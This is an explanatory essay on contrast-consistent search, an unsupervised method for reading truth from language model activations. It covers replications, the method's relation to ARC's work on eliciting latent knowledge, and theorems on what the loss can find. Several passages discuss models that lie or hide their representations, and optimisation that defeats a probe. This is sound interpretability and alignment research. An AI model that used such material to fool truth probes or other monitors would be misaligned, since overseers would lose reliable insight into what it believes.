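For this reason Fry and colleagues advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they tried CCS on two parts of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. The probe's outputs looked much more confident on the activations of the encoder, which reads the input, than on those of the decoder, which writes the answer. Yet it was right 52.3% of the time on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. (UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, so the 97.8% may be unusually high.)

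A replication, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023), found a similar problem by measuring the CCS loss on questions the probe had not trained on. The trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, which is the lowest loss a constant answer can get, by always answering 0.4. The probes often judged both halves of a pair true or both false. Accuracy remained high because the correct half usually had the higher probability.

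A chart in the original paper showed answers neatly separated into confident groups, but the paper did not mention that the chart used training data. Burns, replying under Roger's post, agreed that the paper should have mentioned this. But he thought the distinction between training and test data was not essential for CCS, because CCS needs no labels and so can always be trained on the questions one wants answered.

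### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder and a decoder. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and were trained to fill in blanks. GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it, as most chatbots do. All six are small and old by today's standards, so their accuracies are useful for comparing methods but not for judging what knowledge current models contain.

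The ten datasets covered the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news and encyclopedia articles, whether one text implies or answers another, plausible causes and story endings, yes-or-no questions, and physical common sense. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 if that was all it had. They used 60% for training without labels and 40% for testing, and phrased each dataset's questions in about nine ways. They trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels.

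Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which takes whichever answer the model assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the cut-off until the predictions were split evenly between the two answers. This raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained logistic regression on the same activations to serve as an upper limit. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and phrasings.

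| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| **Mean of these five** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the means because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. This is a sound reason, but including T0 would shrink CCS's lead over zero-shot answering from 4 points to about 1.

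The lead also depends heavily on T5, where it is 12.7 points. It averages less than 2 points across the other four models included in the mean. The researchers put the standard error of their accuracies at no more than about 0.8 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a 4-point difference. But this standard error does not cover the variation between models, which is much larger.

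The researchers were less concerned with the size of the lead than with whether unlabelled activations were enough to answer questions at all. CCS's average accuracy of 71.2% suggested that they often were. Its accuracy also varied less across phrasings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answering.

CCS trains its probe without labels, but some of the models it was tested on had been trained with them. UnifiedQA had been trained on questions with answers, and Burns and colleagues had trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa further on labelled examples of whether one sentence implies another, because those two models cannot easily answer questions otherwise. In a separate test, they used a DeBERTa without this extra training and put the candidate answer in the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the last token should carry little information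 about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while an adapted zero-shot method reached 71.6%. This is good evidence that the probe was not just reading the model's output, although judging a review's sentiment is one of the easier tasks.

### Simpler variants

Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that don't use the CCS losses. Both start from the difference between the centred activations of each pair, *g*⁺ − *g*⁻. If the two versions of a question differ only in that one is true, these differences should vary from pair to pair mainly according to which version is true.

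One variant applies PCA to these differences and splits them at zero along the first direction it finds. Its average accuracy was 70.1%. The other variant looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, by minimising

(variance below zero + variance above zero) / total variance.

Rescaling all the values along a direction does not change this ratio, whereas PCA favours directions with large values. The clustering variant reached 70.2%. Burns and colleagues took these results as evidence that truth is a prominent feature in the models, though the results also raise the question of how much the consistency requirement contributes.

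The PCA variant can fail where CCS succeeds. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself, PCA got 51% accuracy on statements about which country a city is in, while CCS got 98%. The direction with the second-largest variation would have given 97%, so the activations did contain information about truth, but something else in them varied more.

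CCS also needed little data. It sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results with so little data varied greatly between datasets. This too suggests that a useful direction is easy to find, at least in these models and on these tasks.

### When the model's output is wrong

A probe for latent knowledge should keep working when the model's output is false. To test this, Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers before each real question. One answer was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and another was that telescopes work using beams from the eye. The researchers hoped the models would imitate the pattern and give wrong answers despite "knowing" better.

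Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, and its average accuracy over the five models stayed at 71.2%.

It is not clear that UnifiedQA was imitating falsehood. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix with incorrect answers may have lowered accuracy only by making the input unusual. On film reviews, the prefix made UnifiedQA less likely to output "positive" or "negative", and many of the most likely tokens were numbers, presumably because several answers in the prefix were numbers. Burns and colleagues saw this as some evidence of imitation. But a model that produces irrelevant numbers is confused, which is different from stating something it represents as false. The experiment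 is better evidence that CCS can still work when a model's output is disrupted than that it can detect a lie.

The result also depended on which part of the model they tested. The 83.8% figure comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. In the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that in zero-shot accuracy.

### Transfer between tasks

Burns and colleagues trained a CCS probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including some with different answer words. If CCS had found a separate quirk in each dataset, a probe trained on film reviews should be useless for questions about physics. In most cases, the transferred probe did about as well as one trained on the target dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, 0.6 points more than the average without transfer. The researchers guessed that easy tasks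 make good training data because their correct and incorrect answers look especially different.

When they transferred the probe to a new dataset, they centred that dataset's activations separately. A user would therefore need a batch of unlabelled contrast pairs from the new task as well as the probe.

Roger tested the idea more directly by training one probe on all the datasets a model could handle, which he defined as those where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. This single probe was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. He concluded that CCS finds some property the datasets share, but that this property could be something other than the model's beliefs.

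### The trouble with GPT-J

CCS reached only 61.7% accuracy on GPT-J. Logistic regression reached 78.1% on the same activations, so CCS missed much of the information in them. GPT-J is the only autoregressive model among the six, so this result matters more than its share of the average.

Roger traced part of the problem to the last few words of the input. In the original experiments, the input always ended with the candidate answer. When he added a remark such as "That's right!" after it, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while logistic regression was unaffected. CCS's accuracy did not drop in this way on UnifiedQA's encoder. In GPT-J, CCS was more robust to the added words when applied eight layers before the last. Roger tentatively suggests that an autoregressive model builds abstract information in its middle layers and then discards what doesn't help predict the next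 token. After "That's right!", the truth of the earlier statement may no longer help much with that prediction.

Schouten and Bloem's results on a later autoregressive model, Llama-2-7b, show that the weakness is not universal. Using activations from a middle layer, they got 99% or 100% accuracy on simple statements about cities, numerical comparisons and translations. On two of the harder datasets from the original paper, accuracy was 59% for causes and effects and 54% for whether one text implies another.

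On some datasets, accuracy also depended on the random starting point. Over 30 runs on another set of questions about implication, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and individual probes ranged from about 50% to 90%. Keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, solves this problem only if runs with lower loss are reliably more accurate.

### Which side means "true"?

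Even if a CCS probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly, training cannot determine which group is true. Reversing the signs of *w* and *b* turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then has 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 either way. A probe that marks every true statement as true therefore has the same loss as one that marks every true statement as false.

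To choose between the two interpretations, Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy of each using test-set labels and reported the higher one. They stated this in their description of the method and said they did it for simplicity, but it complicates their claim to use no supervision. It also means that CCS cannot score below 50%, whereas zero-shot answering and logistic regression can.

The choice uses only one bit of information per test set. If the predictions were coin flips, picking the better interpretation over 400 questions would raise expected accuracy from 50% to only about 52%. The effect is much larger for probes. Roger tested probes left at their random starting values, which would average 50% if the interpretation were fixed in advance, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely. With the better interpretation, they averaged 75% on some easy datasets.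 This is because many directions in the activations are correlated with truth, positively or negatively, and the test labels are used to choose the sign.

Roger objected that comparing CCS with 50% accuracy is misleading, and said that later work should use random probes as the baseline. Burns agreed about the baseline but noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy means making a fifth as many errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

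Fry and colleagues made a broader comparison, using five datasets and activations from three models. Random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, CCS 71.1%, and probes trained with labels 86.7%. On GPT-Neo, another autoregressive model, CCS got 55.1% and the random probes 56.0%. CCS's advantage over an arbitrary direction is therefore modest on average and can disappear. The original paper's comparison with zero-shot answering must also favour CCS somewhat, probably most where both are close to 50%.

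The scoring rule also affects the transfer results. If each test set is scored under whichever interpretation gives the higher accuracy, a probe could score well on two datasets even though high values meant "true" in one and "false" in the other. High transfer accuracy therefore shows only that the same direction separates true answers from false ones in both datasets.

### Settling it without labels

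In an appendix, Burns and colleagues sketched a way to resolve the ambiguity with logic alone. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22+59=237" in the other. If the grouping is right, one sentence is true and the other false, though we don't yet know which. Joining them with "and" must then produce a false sentence, and joining them with "or" a true one. The group where the probe puts the "and" sentences is therefore the false one.

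They did not test this proposal. In the workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. They also worked on its poor performance with autoregressive models.

The proposal works only if the model can evaluate compound sentences and represents their truth the same way it represents the truth of simple ones. Since there is just one bit to determine, the probe only has to be right about most compound sentences. Some models may not meet even this requirement. *CCS on compound sentences*, a blog post based on about 500 evaluations, found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B but showed some transfer in Llama 3 70B.

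Researchers have continued to use test labels when evaluating CCS. When Wen and colleagues ran it as a baseline in 2025, they reported its accuracy with the better of the two interpretations and the best layer. Even so, CCS reached only 67% at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA, and 53% on Alpaca, a dataset for comparing assistants' replies. Accuracy varied considerably between layers, so a user without labels would need another way to choose a layer.

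### Limits the researchers named

Burns and colleagues presented CCS as a proof of concept. It handles only questions with two possible answers, and they had not tried it on questions without a clear-cut answer. They listed three things to improve: its reliability, the calibration of its probabilities and its 12.5-point gap to logistic regression. They also suggested adding more consistency constraints, which Burns hoped might eventually help separate a model's own view from what a person would say.

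They had also not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable experimental setup. They suggested it might help with an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deceiving other players. Such an agent might learn to lie convincingly while still representing internally that it was lying. They thought detecting this could require changing the method to ensure that it recovered whether a statement was true, not merely what the model was saying.

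CCS can work only if the model's activations contain a direction that separates true inputs from false ones, which is its most basic requirement. For such a direction to exist, the model must be able to evaluate whether a statement is true, and it must do so while processing the statement. Burns and colleagues did not know when both conditions hold. A model like the predictor in ARC's SmartVault might represent that the diamond is gone without ever evaluating the sentence "The diamond is safe", in which case CCS would have no truth direction to find.

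## Was contrast-consistent search independent of ARC's work?

Burns and colleagues knew ARC's work by the time they published CCS. They published a year after ARC, cited its report and thanked Christiano for discussions. It is unclear whether ARC's work first led them to the problem, but the method seems to have come from elsewhere. By Burns's account, it grew out of experiments with clustering, and he came to see it as a search for logical consistency only near the end.

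### Dates, citations and thanks

When the Alignment Research Center announced its report in December 2021, it described eliciting latent knowledge as an open problem central to AI alignment. The CCS preprint appeared on 7 December 2022, and the forum post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* soon welcomed it as a new approach to ARC's problem. Burns and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations.

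Burns and colleagues discuss ARC's report in their section on related work. They write that both projects try to get knowledge out of models even when people cannot evaluate it. In their view, ARC treats this as a worst-case theoretical problem, while they treat it as an empirical one on which researchers can make progress with current models. Their title also echoes ARC's phrase "latent knowledge". Their reference list includes five other works that Christiano helped write, on training models with human feedback and on using AI to help people supervise AI.

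In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Christiano and Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, for discussions "regarding the longer-term impacts of this work". They also thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources early in the project. This wording suggests that Christiano and Barnes influenced the authors' view of the method's possible long-term uses more than they influenced its design, but it isn't enough to establish who suggested what.

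A companion post from the same month, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), shows a closer connection. Burns tells alignment researchers that his problem is similar to ARC's in many ways, and he offers ARC's definition of honesty to anyone who wants a concrete one. He also credits Barnes with an idea for distinguishing a future model's beliefs from its predictions of what people would say, though CCS does not use this idea.

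Neither the paper nor the post gives a start date for the project, so it is unclear whether Burns began before ARC's report came out. If he did, he may have arrived at some version of the problem independently, but by the time he published he was describing it in relation to ARC's version.

The only funding the paper mentions is Burns's AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Even if Open Philanthropy also funded ARC, that would be little evidence of where the method came from.

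### Older sources

Both groups could draw on earlier work. The argument that raters cannot reliably reward true answers if they cannot tell which answers are true is central to ARC's report, but Burns and colleagues attribute it to *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, March 2021). On the risk that language models produce false text, they also cite *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, September 2021) and *Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, October 2021), which is about developing and governing AI that does not lie.

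Jacob Steinhardt, one of the CCS paper's four authors, had also co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so at least one member of the team was working on closely related questions before ARC published its report.

ARC's more distinctive contribution was the idea of the human simulator. The CCS paper does not discuss it, as Burns acknowledges in the companion post, where he warns that CCS might find "what a human would say" instead of what the model believes. ARC's influence is therefore easier to see in how he explained the work to alignment researchers than in the experiments.

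The method had precedents outside alignment research too. Burns and colleagues cite two 2022 papers on prompting, *Maieutic Prompting* and *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, that also use logical or semantic consistency without labels. Those methods start from the model's outputs, which CCS avoids. Burns and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper on gender bias in word vectors for the idea of finding a direction from pairs of inputs. That paper's technique needed labels, but CCS doesn't, because a researcher can attach "yes" and "no" to any question without knowing which is correct.

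Even the general idea of finding a model's knowledge without supervision may not have been new. In a later comment under Burns's post, a reviewer first credited the paper with introducing the idea. After others objected, the reviewer changed this to say that the paper had brought it far more attention.

### From clustering to consistency

Burns said he arrived at CCS through several rounds of thinking and experiment. He began with a strong intuition that something like it should be possible, but for a while his experiments showed no sign of it. He eventually got a PCA-based method to work some of the time, and further adjustments made it more reliable. This method became the PCA variant in the paper.

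He noticed that a good direction often appeared among the top two principal components, but not always as the first. He also saw no strong reason to prefer directions with high variance, because the scale of an activation can be arbitrary. Multiplying one activation by ten and dividing the next layer's corresponding weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but it may change the direction PCA picks.

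Suppose the differences between paired activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1, depending on which answer is true. The second reflects tone and is spread evenly between −3 and 3. The variance is 1 for truth and 3 for tone, so PCA picks tone. Multiplying the truth coordinate by ten raises its variance to 100, and PCA then picks truth, although the activations contain no new information.

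Burns's next method, the clustering variant in the paper, does not have this weakness. It minimises the ratio of variance within the two groups to total variance. In the example, this ratio is 0 for truth and (0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.5 for tone, so the method selects truth. Multiplying either coordinate by ten does not change the result.

Burns found this version somewhat more reliable, but became dissatisfied with thinking about the problem as clustering. He wanted an approach that did not depend on truth being a straight direction in the activations, and that described what a feature does instead of how the points are arranged. He began to interpret the clustering methods as searches for a direction that satisfies consistency properties. After more experiments, this interpretation led to CCS.

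This is Burns's own recollection, given after the paper came out. The paper partly supports it, since it includes both earlier methods and they are only about one percentage point less accurate than CCS on average. ARC had discussed consistency checks a year earlier, and those could have influenced him. But ARC used them to look for signs of human reasoning in a reporter's answers, and expected that a bad reporter could learn to hide those signs. Burns was searching for a feature that flips when a statement is negated, and he does not mention ARC's checks in his account of how he developed CCS.

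### Between theory and experiment

Burns was dissatisfied with both usual ways of studying alignment. He worried that much theoretical work was either disconnected from real systems or too hard to make progress on. He thought much empirical work avoided the central difficulty because its methods would stop working once models surpassed people. For example, human feedback is more or less sufficient for a model like GPT-3 because people can usually judge its answers, but this gives little reason to expect it to work for "GPT-n", his name for a much more capable successor.

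Burns's solution was to work on methods that do not require anyone to know the answer. A researcher trains a CCS probe the same way whether the questions are easy or beyond human knowledge, so good results on easy questions may be evidence about hard ones. He wanted to avoid relying on the model's outputs as well as human labels, because a model trained on human text mostly predicts what people would say.

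He admitted that current and future models might differ in ways that weaken this evidence. He guessed that current models represent roughly what people would call true, and that superhuman models might also represent their own view separately. If so, a method could work well on current models because they have only one truth-like feature to find, but find the wrong one in superhuman models.

Burns imagines GPT-n, a language model that has learned to predict future news articles from their dates, just as the predictor in ARC's SmartVault forecasts video. Both models would have to know a great deal about the world to predict so well, and people would not know how to extract that knowledge from either. But Burns was willing to assume that GPT-n would not actively try to obscure its internal representations. He also expected to rely on structure that real networks happen to have, even if no theory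 guarantees it. ARC's breaker could defeat such a method by describing a conceivable network without that structure.

A commenter objected that a method relying on such incidental structure would probably fail if anyone optimised against it, for instance by training a model to satisfy the probe. Burns agreed that his proposal, as it stood, would not withstand this. He still considered the problem it addressed a natural part of the larger one, and thought solving it would teach researchers a lot. He suggested that even without such optimisation, the method might provide something like a trustworthy superhuman system for answering questions.

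The objection matters a great deal for the SmartVault, where an automatic search looks for highly rated plans. If the ratings depended on a probe, the search could find plans for which the probe gave wrong answers. A probe that people used only to learn what a model knows would be much less exposed to this kind of search.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano responded to the post in a long comment, which Burns answered in detail. Christiano mostly agreed with the post and liked the idea of studying methods for which human ability is not an important dividing line. But he disagreed about why alignment researchers had paid little attention to unsupervised methods. Burns thought they had considered such methods practically impossible, and that his paper had shown otherwise. Christiano called this somewhat overstated.

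In Christiano's view, how simply a model represents truth mattered more than whether a method uses labels. Unsupervised methods mostly work when the representation is simple enough, but supervised methods that penalise complexity need a very similar assumption. If truth is a single direction, an honest reporter only has to read off a position along it, which is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in ARC's report, since those require working out which answer will look true. Penalising complexity would then succeed, although it fails in ARC's worst case.

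Christiano concluded that other truth-like features would not be a serious problem if researchers could find such a simple representation. The argument is convincing when the bad reporter has to calculate what a person would say. It is weaker if the model has already calculated this and stores it along another direction, because a linear probe can then read either direction with equal ease.

They also differed on how useful labels are. Christiano thought that adding any available labels could only make a method more likely to work, but that a method that needed them to perform well was probably fitting its training examples in a way that would not generalise. He considered training on consistency and checking with labels, or training on labels and checking for consistency. Burns agreed that unsupervised methods were mostly helpful for validation, but did not see how the second option would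 work, since finding that a supervised probe was also consistent would reveal little. He hoped to specify enough properties of truth that no other feature would have all of them, and doubted that human oversight would help much with this. He aimed his criticism more at proposals that depend heavily on human feedback than at Christiano's current thinking about ARC's problem.

### Knowledge without language

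Burns had also worried in his post that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences. His example was MuZero, a game-playing system whose superhuman concepts are not tied to language.

This worried Christiano most, especially for future models whose training no longer ties their beliefs to human text. He wanted to know whether methods like CCS would work on a network trained to play Go, which has never learned from true sentences. Burns replied that he was already working on such questions. A test like this would be closer to the SmartVault than any experiment in the CCS paper, because ARC's predictor learns about diamonds and robbers from video.

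Burns argued that even superhuman language models would probably represent whether a sentence is true. Suppose someone gives GPT-n a series of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then asks another. If the model knows the answer, it should continue the pattern by answering correctly. To do so, Burns argued, it has to infer that the text comes from a truthful source, much as a model infers the mood of a review to predict the next words. He therefore expected truth to become a feature in the model's activations.

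Christiano accepted that the model would continue the pattern and would represent truth in some sense, but he was not convinced that the representation would be easy to read. He thought the important comparison was between the complexity of reporting the truth and that of using the same knowledge to give whatever answer minimises the training loss. Still, he thought reporting the truth was more likely than not to be simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level. He wanted researchers to prioritise testing this.

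Burns put the chance that his hypothesis was true "in the relevant sense" at about 75–80%, and guessed that Christiano's figure might be around 60%. The hypothesis would count as true if superhuman models represented truth much as current models do, or if developers could easily change the prompt or the training to make them do so. Most of Burns's probability came from the second possibility, so his estimate is not the chance that CCS will work on an unmodified future model.

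### What the results showed

Christiano and Burns also interpreted the results differently. Christiano was not surprised that CCS could match zero-shot answering, because a model about to give an answer presumably represents something very similar to that answer in a clean form. He found it more informative to look at how far CCS went beyond zero-shot answering. Burns agreed that such a representation was unsurprising, but he would have expected to need labels to find it.

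Christiano estimated that CCS covered about half of the gap between zero-shot answering and logistic regression trained with labels. One can check this against the published accuracies:

share of the gap closed = (CCS − zero-shot) / (logistic regression − zero-shot)

Plain zero-shot answering averaged 62.8% accuracy, CCS 71.2% and logistic regression 83.7%. CCS therefore closed 8.4 points of the 20.9-point gap between plain zero-shot answering and logistic regression, or 40%. Measured from calibrated zero-shot answering, which averaged 67.2%, CCS closed 4.0 of 16.5 points, or 24%. The share closed varies widely across the models that Burns and colleagues tested.

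| Model | Gap closed from plain zero-shot | Gap closed from calibrated zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 10% | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 34% | 26% |
| T5 | 55% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 41% | 18% |
| **Using the five-model averages** | **40%** | **24%** |

"About half" is a generous rounding of 40%, and only T5 comes close to it when measured from the calibrated baseline. Christiano was commenting on the December 2022 preprint, which described a slightly different way of normalising the activations than the later version did, so he may have seen somewhat different accuracies.

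The calibrated baseline is the fairer one. Calibration needs no labels, but it relies on the two answers being about equally common. CCS benefits from the same balance when it centres the activations.

Christiano pointed out that even a shortfall from logistic regression is hard to interpret. Closing only half the gap would look like a negative result if logistic regression simply recovered the model's honest answers. However, a probe probably also learns from labels what the task is. On film reviews, for instance, it may learn where the dataset's line between positive and negative falls. Some of the remaining gap may therefore not reflect knowledge that CCS missed. But Burns and colleagues used test labels to decide which side of the CCS probe meant "true", which raises its score. These biases work in opposite directions, so 24% is only a rough measure of how much knowledge CCS recovered.

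The accuracies also do not establish that truth is a straight direction. Christiano noted that logistic regression is linear too, so comparing CCS with it cannot show how much information a more complex probe would find. Burns said that in preliminary experiments, a small neural network trained with the CCS loss had performed similarly to a linear probe, but less reliably. He suspected that the linear probe was enough because current models represent what a person would call true in a roughly linear way. He agreed that the paper gave little evidence about how future models would represent answers that people do not know.

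### The two approaches compared

The later review, in the comments under Burns's post, describes CCS as a variant of "empirical, average-case" ELK. This description is fair as long as readers don't treat average-case success as progress on ARC's worst case.

| | ARC's report | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How can developers train a reporter to say what a model knows, and not what a person would conclude from the evidence? | Can researchers answer yes-or-no questions from a language model's activations, without using labels or the model's output? |
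| **Method** | A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker looks for a conceivable case in which it fails. | A linear probe learns to give the two halves of each contrast pair confident, opposite probabilities. |
| **Standard of success** | The strategy must work however training shapes the model, and need only slightly more computation than ordinary training. | The probe should answer accurately on existing models, using datasets whose correct answers people already know. |
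| **Evidence** | Arguments and counterexamples on paper, with no strategy that survived the worst case | 71.2% average accuracy on five models, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot answering, with no tests on superhuman knowledge or deliberate lying |

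## Does the consistency requirement single out knowledge?

The consistency requirement does not single out knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant, can satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does. The proof does not show which property a real probe will find. Later experiments and analyses suggest that this depends mostly on how researchers construct the contrast pairs and on which differences within the pairs are largest.

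### Any feature can reach zero loss

Suppose every item in a dataset is a question with a proposed answer, and the two halves of its contrast pair end in "true" and "false". Let *h*(*q*) be 1 if the question *q* begins with "What" and 0 if it begins with "Why". This feature has nothing to do with whether the proposed answer is right. Now take a probe with the outputs

*p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*)

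Theorem 1 is that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and that its prediction for each question is *h*(*q*). The proof consists of putting these outputs into the formulas:

consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0

prediction = ½ [*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*

Because *h* is always 0 or 1, either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero, so the confidence loss is zero. The table shows the calculation for both kinds of question.

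| Question begins with | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | [min(1, 0)]² = 0 | 1 |
| "Why" | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | [min(0, 1)]² = 0 | 0 |

The proof works for any choice of feature. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to sort 600 questions into two groups, and each has a probe with zero loss. The correct sorting is just one of them. A supervised loss would use labels to rule out all the others on the training questions, but the CCS loss doesn't rule out any.

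### Swapping the answers one by one

The sigmoid function never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a trained probe can only approach the one in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 also covers probes with outputs in between. Start with any probe *p*, and let *f*(*q*) be its answer to a question, either 1 or 0. Then choose any other feature *g*. Wherever *f*(*q*) differs from *g*(*q*), replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value. The new probe's answers match *g* on every question, and its loss is the same as before. As a formula, the new probe is

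*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ⊕ [*f*(*q*) ⊕ *g*(*q*)]

where *x* is either half of the contrast pair and *a* ⊕ *b* = (1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*. When *a* and *b* are both 0 or 1, this operation is the exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The bracket is therefore 0 where the answers already match, which leaves *p* unchanged, and 1 where they differ, which turns *p* into 1 − *p*.

Suppose a probe gives the two halves of a pair probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Swapping turns these into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this downward bias and replaced the confidence loss with a symmetric version:

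[min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)]²

This is 0.01 before and after the swap. Theorem 2 holds for the symmetric loss, while Theorem 1 holds for both versions.

The ambiguity over which side of a CCS probe means "true" is the special case where every answer is swapped at once, and one bit of information resolves it. Theorem 2 allows a separate choice for every question, so with only the loss to go on, identifying the right probe on 600 questions would take 600 bits.

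### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems do not show that a linear probe can express an arbitrary feature, or that training would find it.

The first limitation may not matter much on the training questions. Schouten and Bloem note that probing datasets can easily contain fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. For instance, 600 contrast pairs produce 1,200 activations, and each of GPT-J's activations has 4,096 numbers. Unless the activations line up in some special way, a linear probe can sort these questions in almost any way with a loss close to zero. Most of these probes would fit noise and fail on new questions. A feature carries over to new questions only if it corresponds to a regular direction in the activations.

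When several probes have the same loss, the one that training finds depends on the learning method's inductive biases, which are its built-in preferences among such solutions. Farquhar and colleagues name the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as possible influences. These could favour knowledge over other features, but the CCS loss gives no reason to expect that. Whether CCS finds truth is therefore an empirical question. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that most of the methods they tested picked out the most salient feature instead of the one specified in the prompt.

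The theorems also cover only consistency between a statement and its negation. A further requirement could exclude many features, such as the rule that "A and B" is true only when both A and B are true. A probe that classifies statements by their first word would break this rule. But the opinions of any reasonably coherent person would satisfy it, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with more consistency requirements could still find such opinions.

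### A puzzle about centring

Farquhar and colleagues also reported experiments in which CCS probes learned to detect irrelevant words that they had inserted into the text. This puzzled readers because CCS seemed designed to prevent it. A probe that only detects "What" gives both halves of a "What" pair a probability of 1, which gives the maximum consistency loss. The probe in Theorem 1 has to combine the first word with the answer word. It gives a high probability to "What" questions ending in "true" and "Why" questions ending in "false", and a low probability to the rest. But CCS subtracts the average of each half of the data to remove the answer word.

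A linear probe also cannot compute this combination from the two words separately. Let *a* be 1 for "What" and −1 for "Why", and let *b* be 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". A linear score has the form *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*. The cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should score above zero, and their scores add up to 2*c*. The cases (1, −1) and (−1, 1) should score below zero, and their scores also add up to 2*c*. Since 2*c* would have to be both positive and negative, no such probe exists.

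Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the language model may already have computed the exclusive-or and stored it along a separate direction. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, *a*, *b* and their product *ab*, which is 1 when the two words match in the sense above and −1 when they don't. If half the questions begin with "What", the average activation is (0, 1, 0) for inputs ending in "true" and (0, −1, 0) for those ending in "false". The table shows the effect of subtracting these averages and the output of a probe that uses only the third number, with a weight of 3.

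| Input | Activation | After centring | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What … true" | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.95 |
| "What … false" | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | 0.05 |
| "Why … true" | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) | 0.05 |
| "Why … false" | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 0.95 |

Centring removes the answer word from the second number but does not change the third. The two probabilities in each pair add up to 1, and the prediction is 0.95 for every "What" question and 0.05 for every "Why" question. This linear probe closely approximates the one in Theorem 1.

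More thorough centring would not easily fix this, because the truth of the whole text also depends on a property of the question combined with the answer word, as the output of the "What" probe does. The text is true if the proposed answer is right and the text ends in "true", or if the proposed answer is wrong and the text ends in "false". A procedure that removed all such combinations would also remove the signal CCS is meant to find.

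Shah suggested that storing the exclusive-or might be useful to a model. With separate directions for *a*, *b* and their exclusive-or, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of *a* and *b* with a single linear step. But he did not claim that models do this for every pair of features.

### Do models really store exclusive-ors?

Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, thought this implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that directions for exclusive-ors are common in models.

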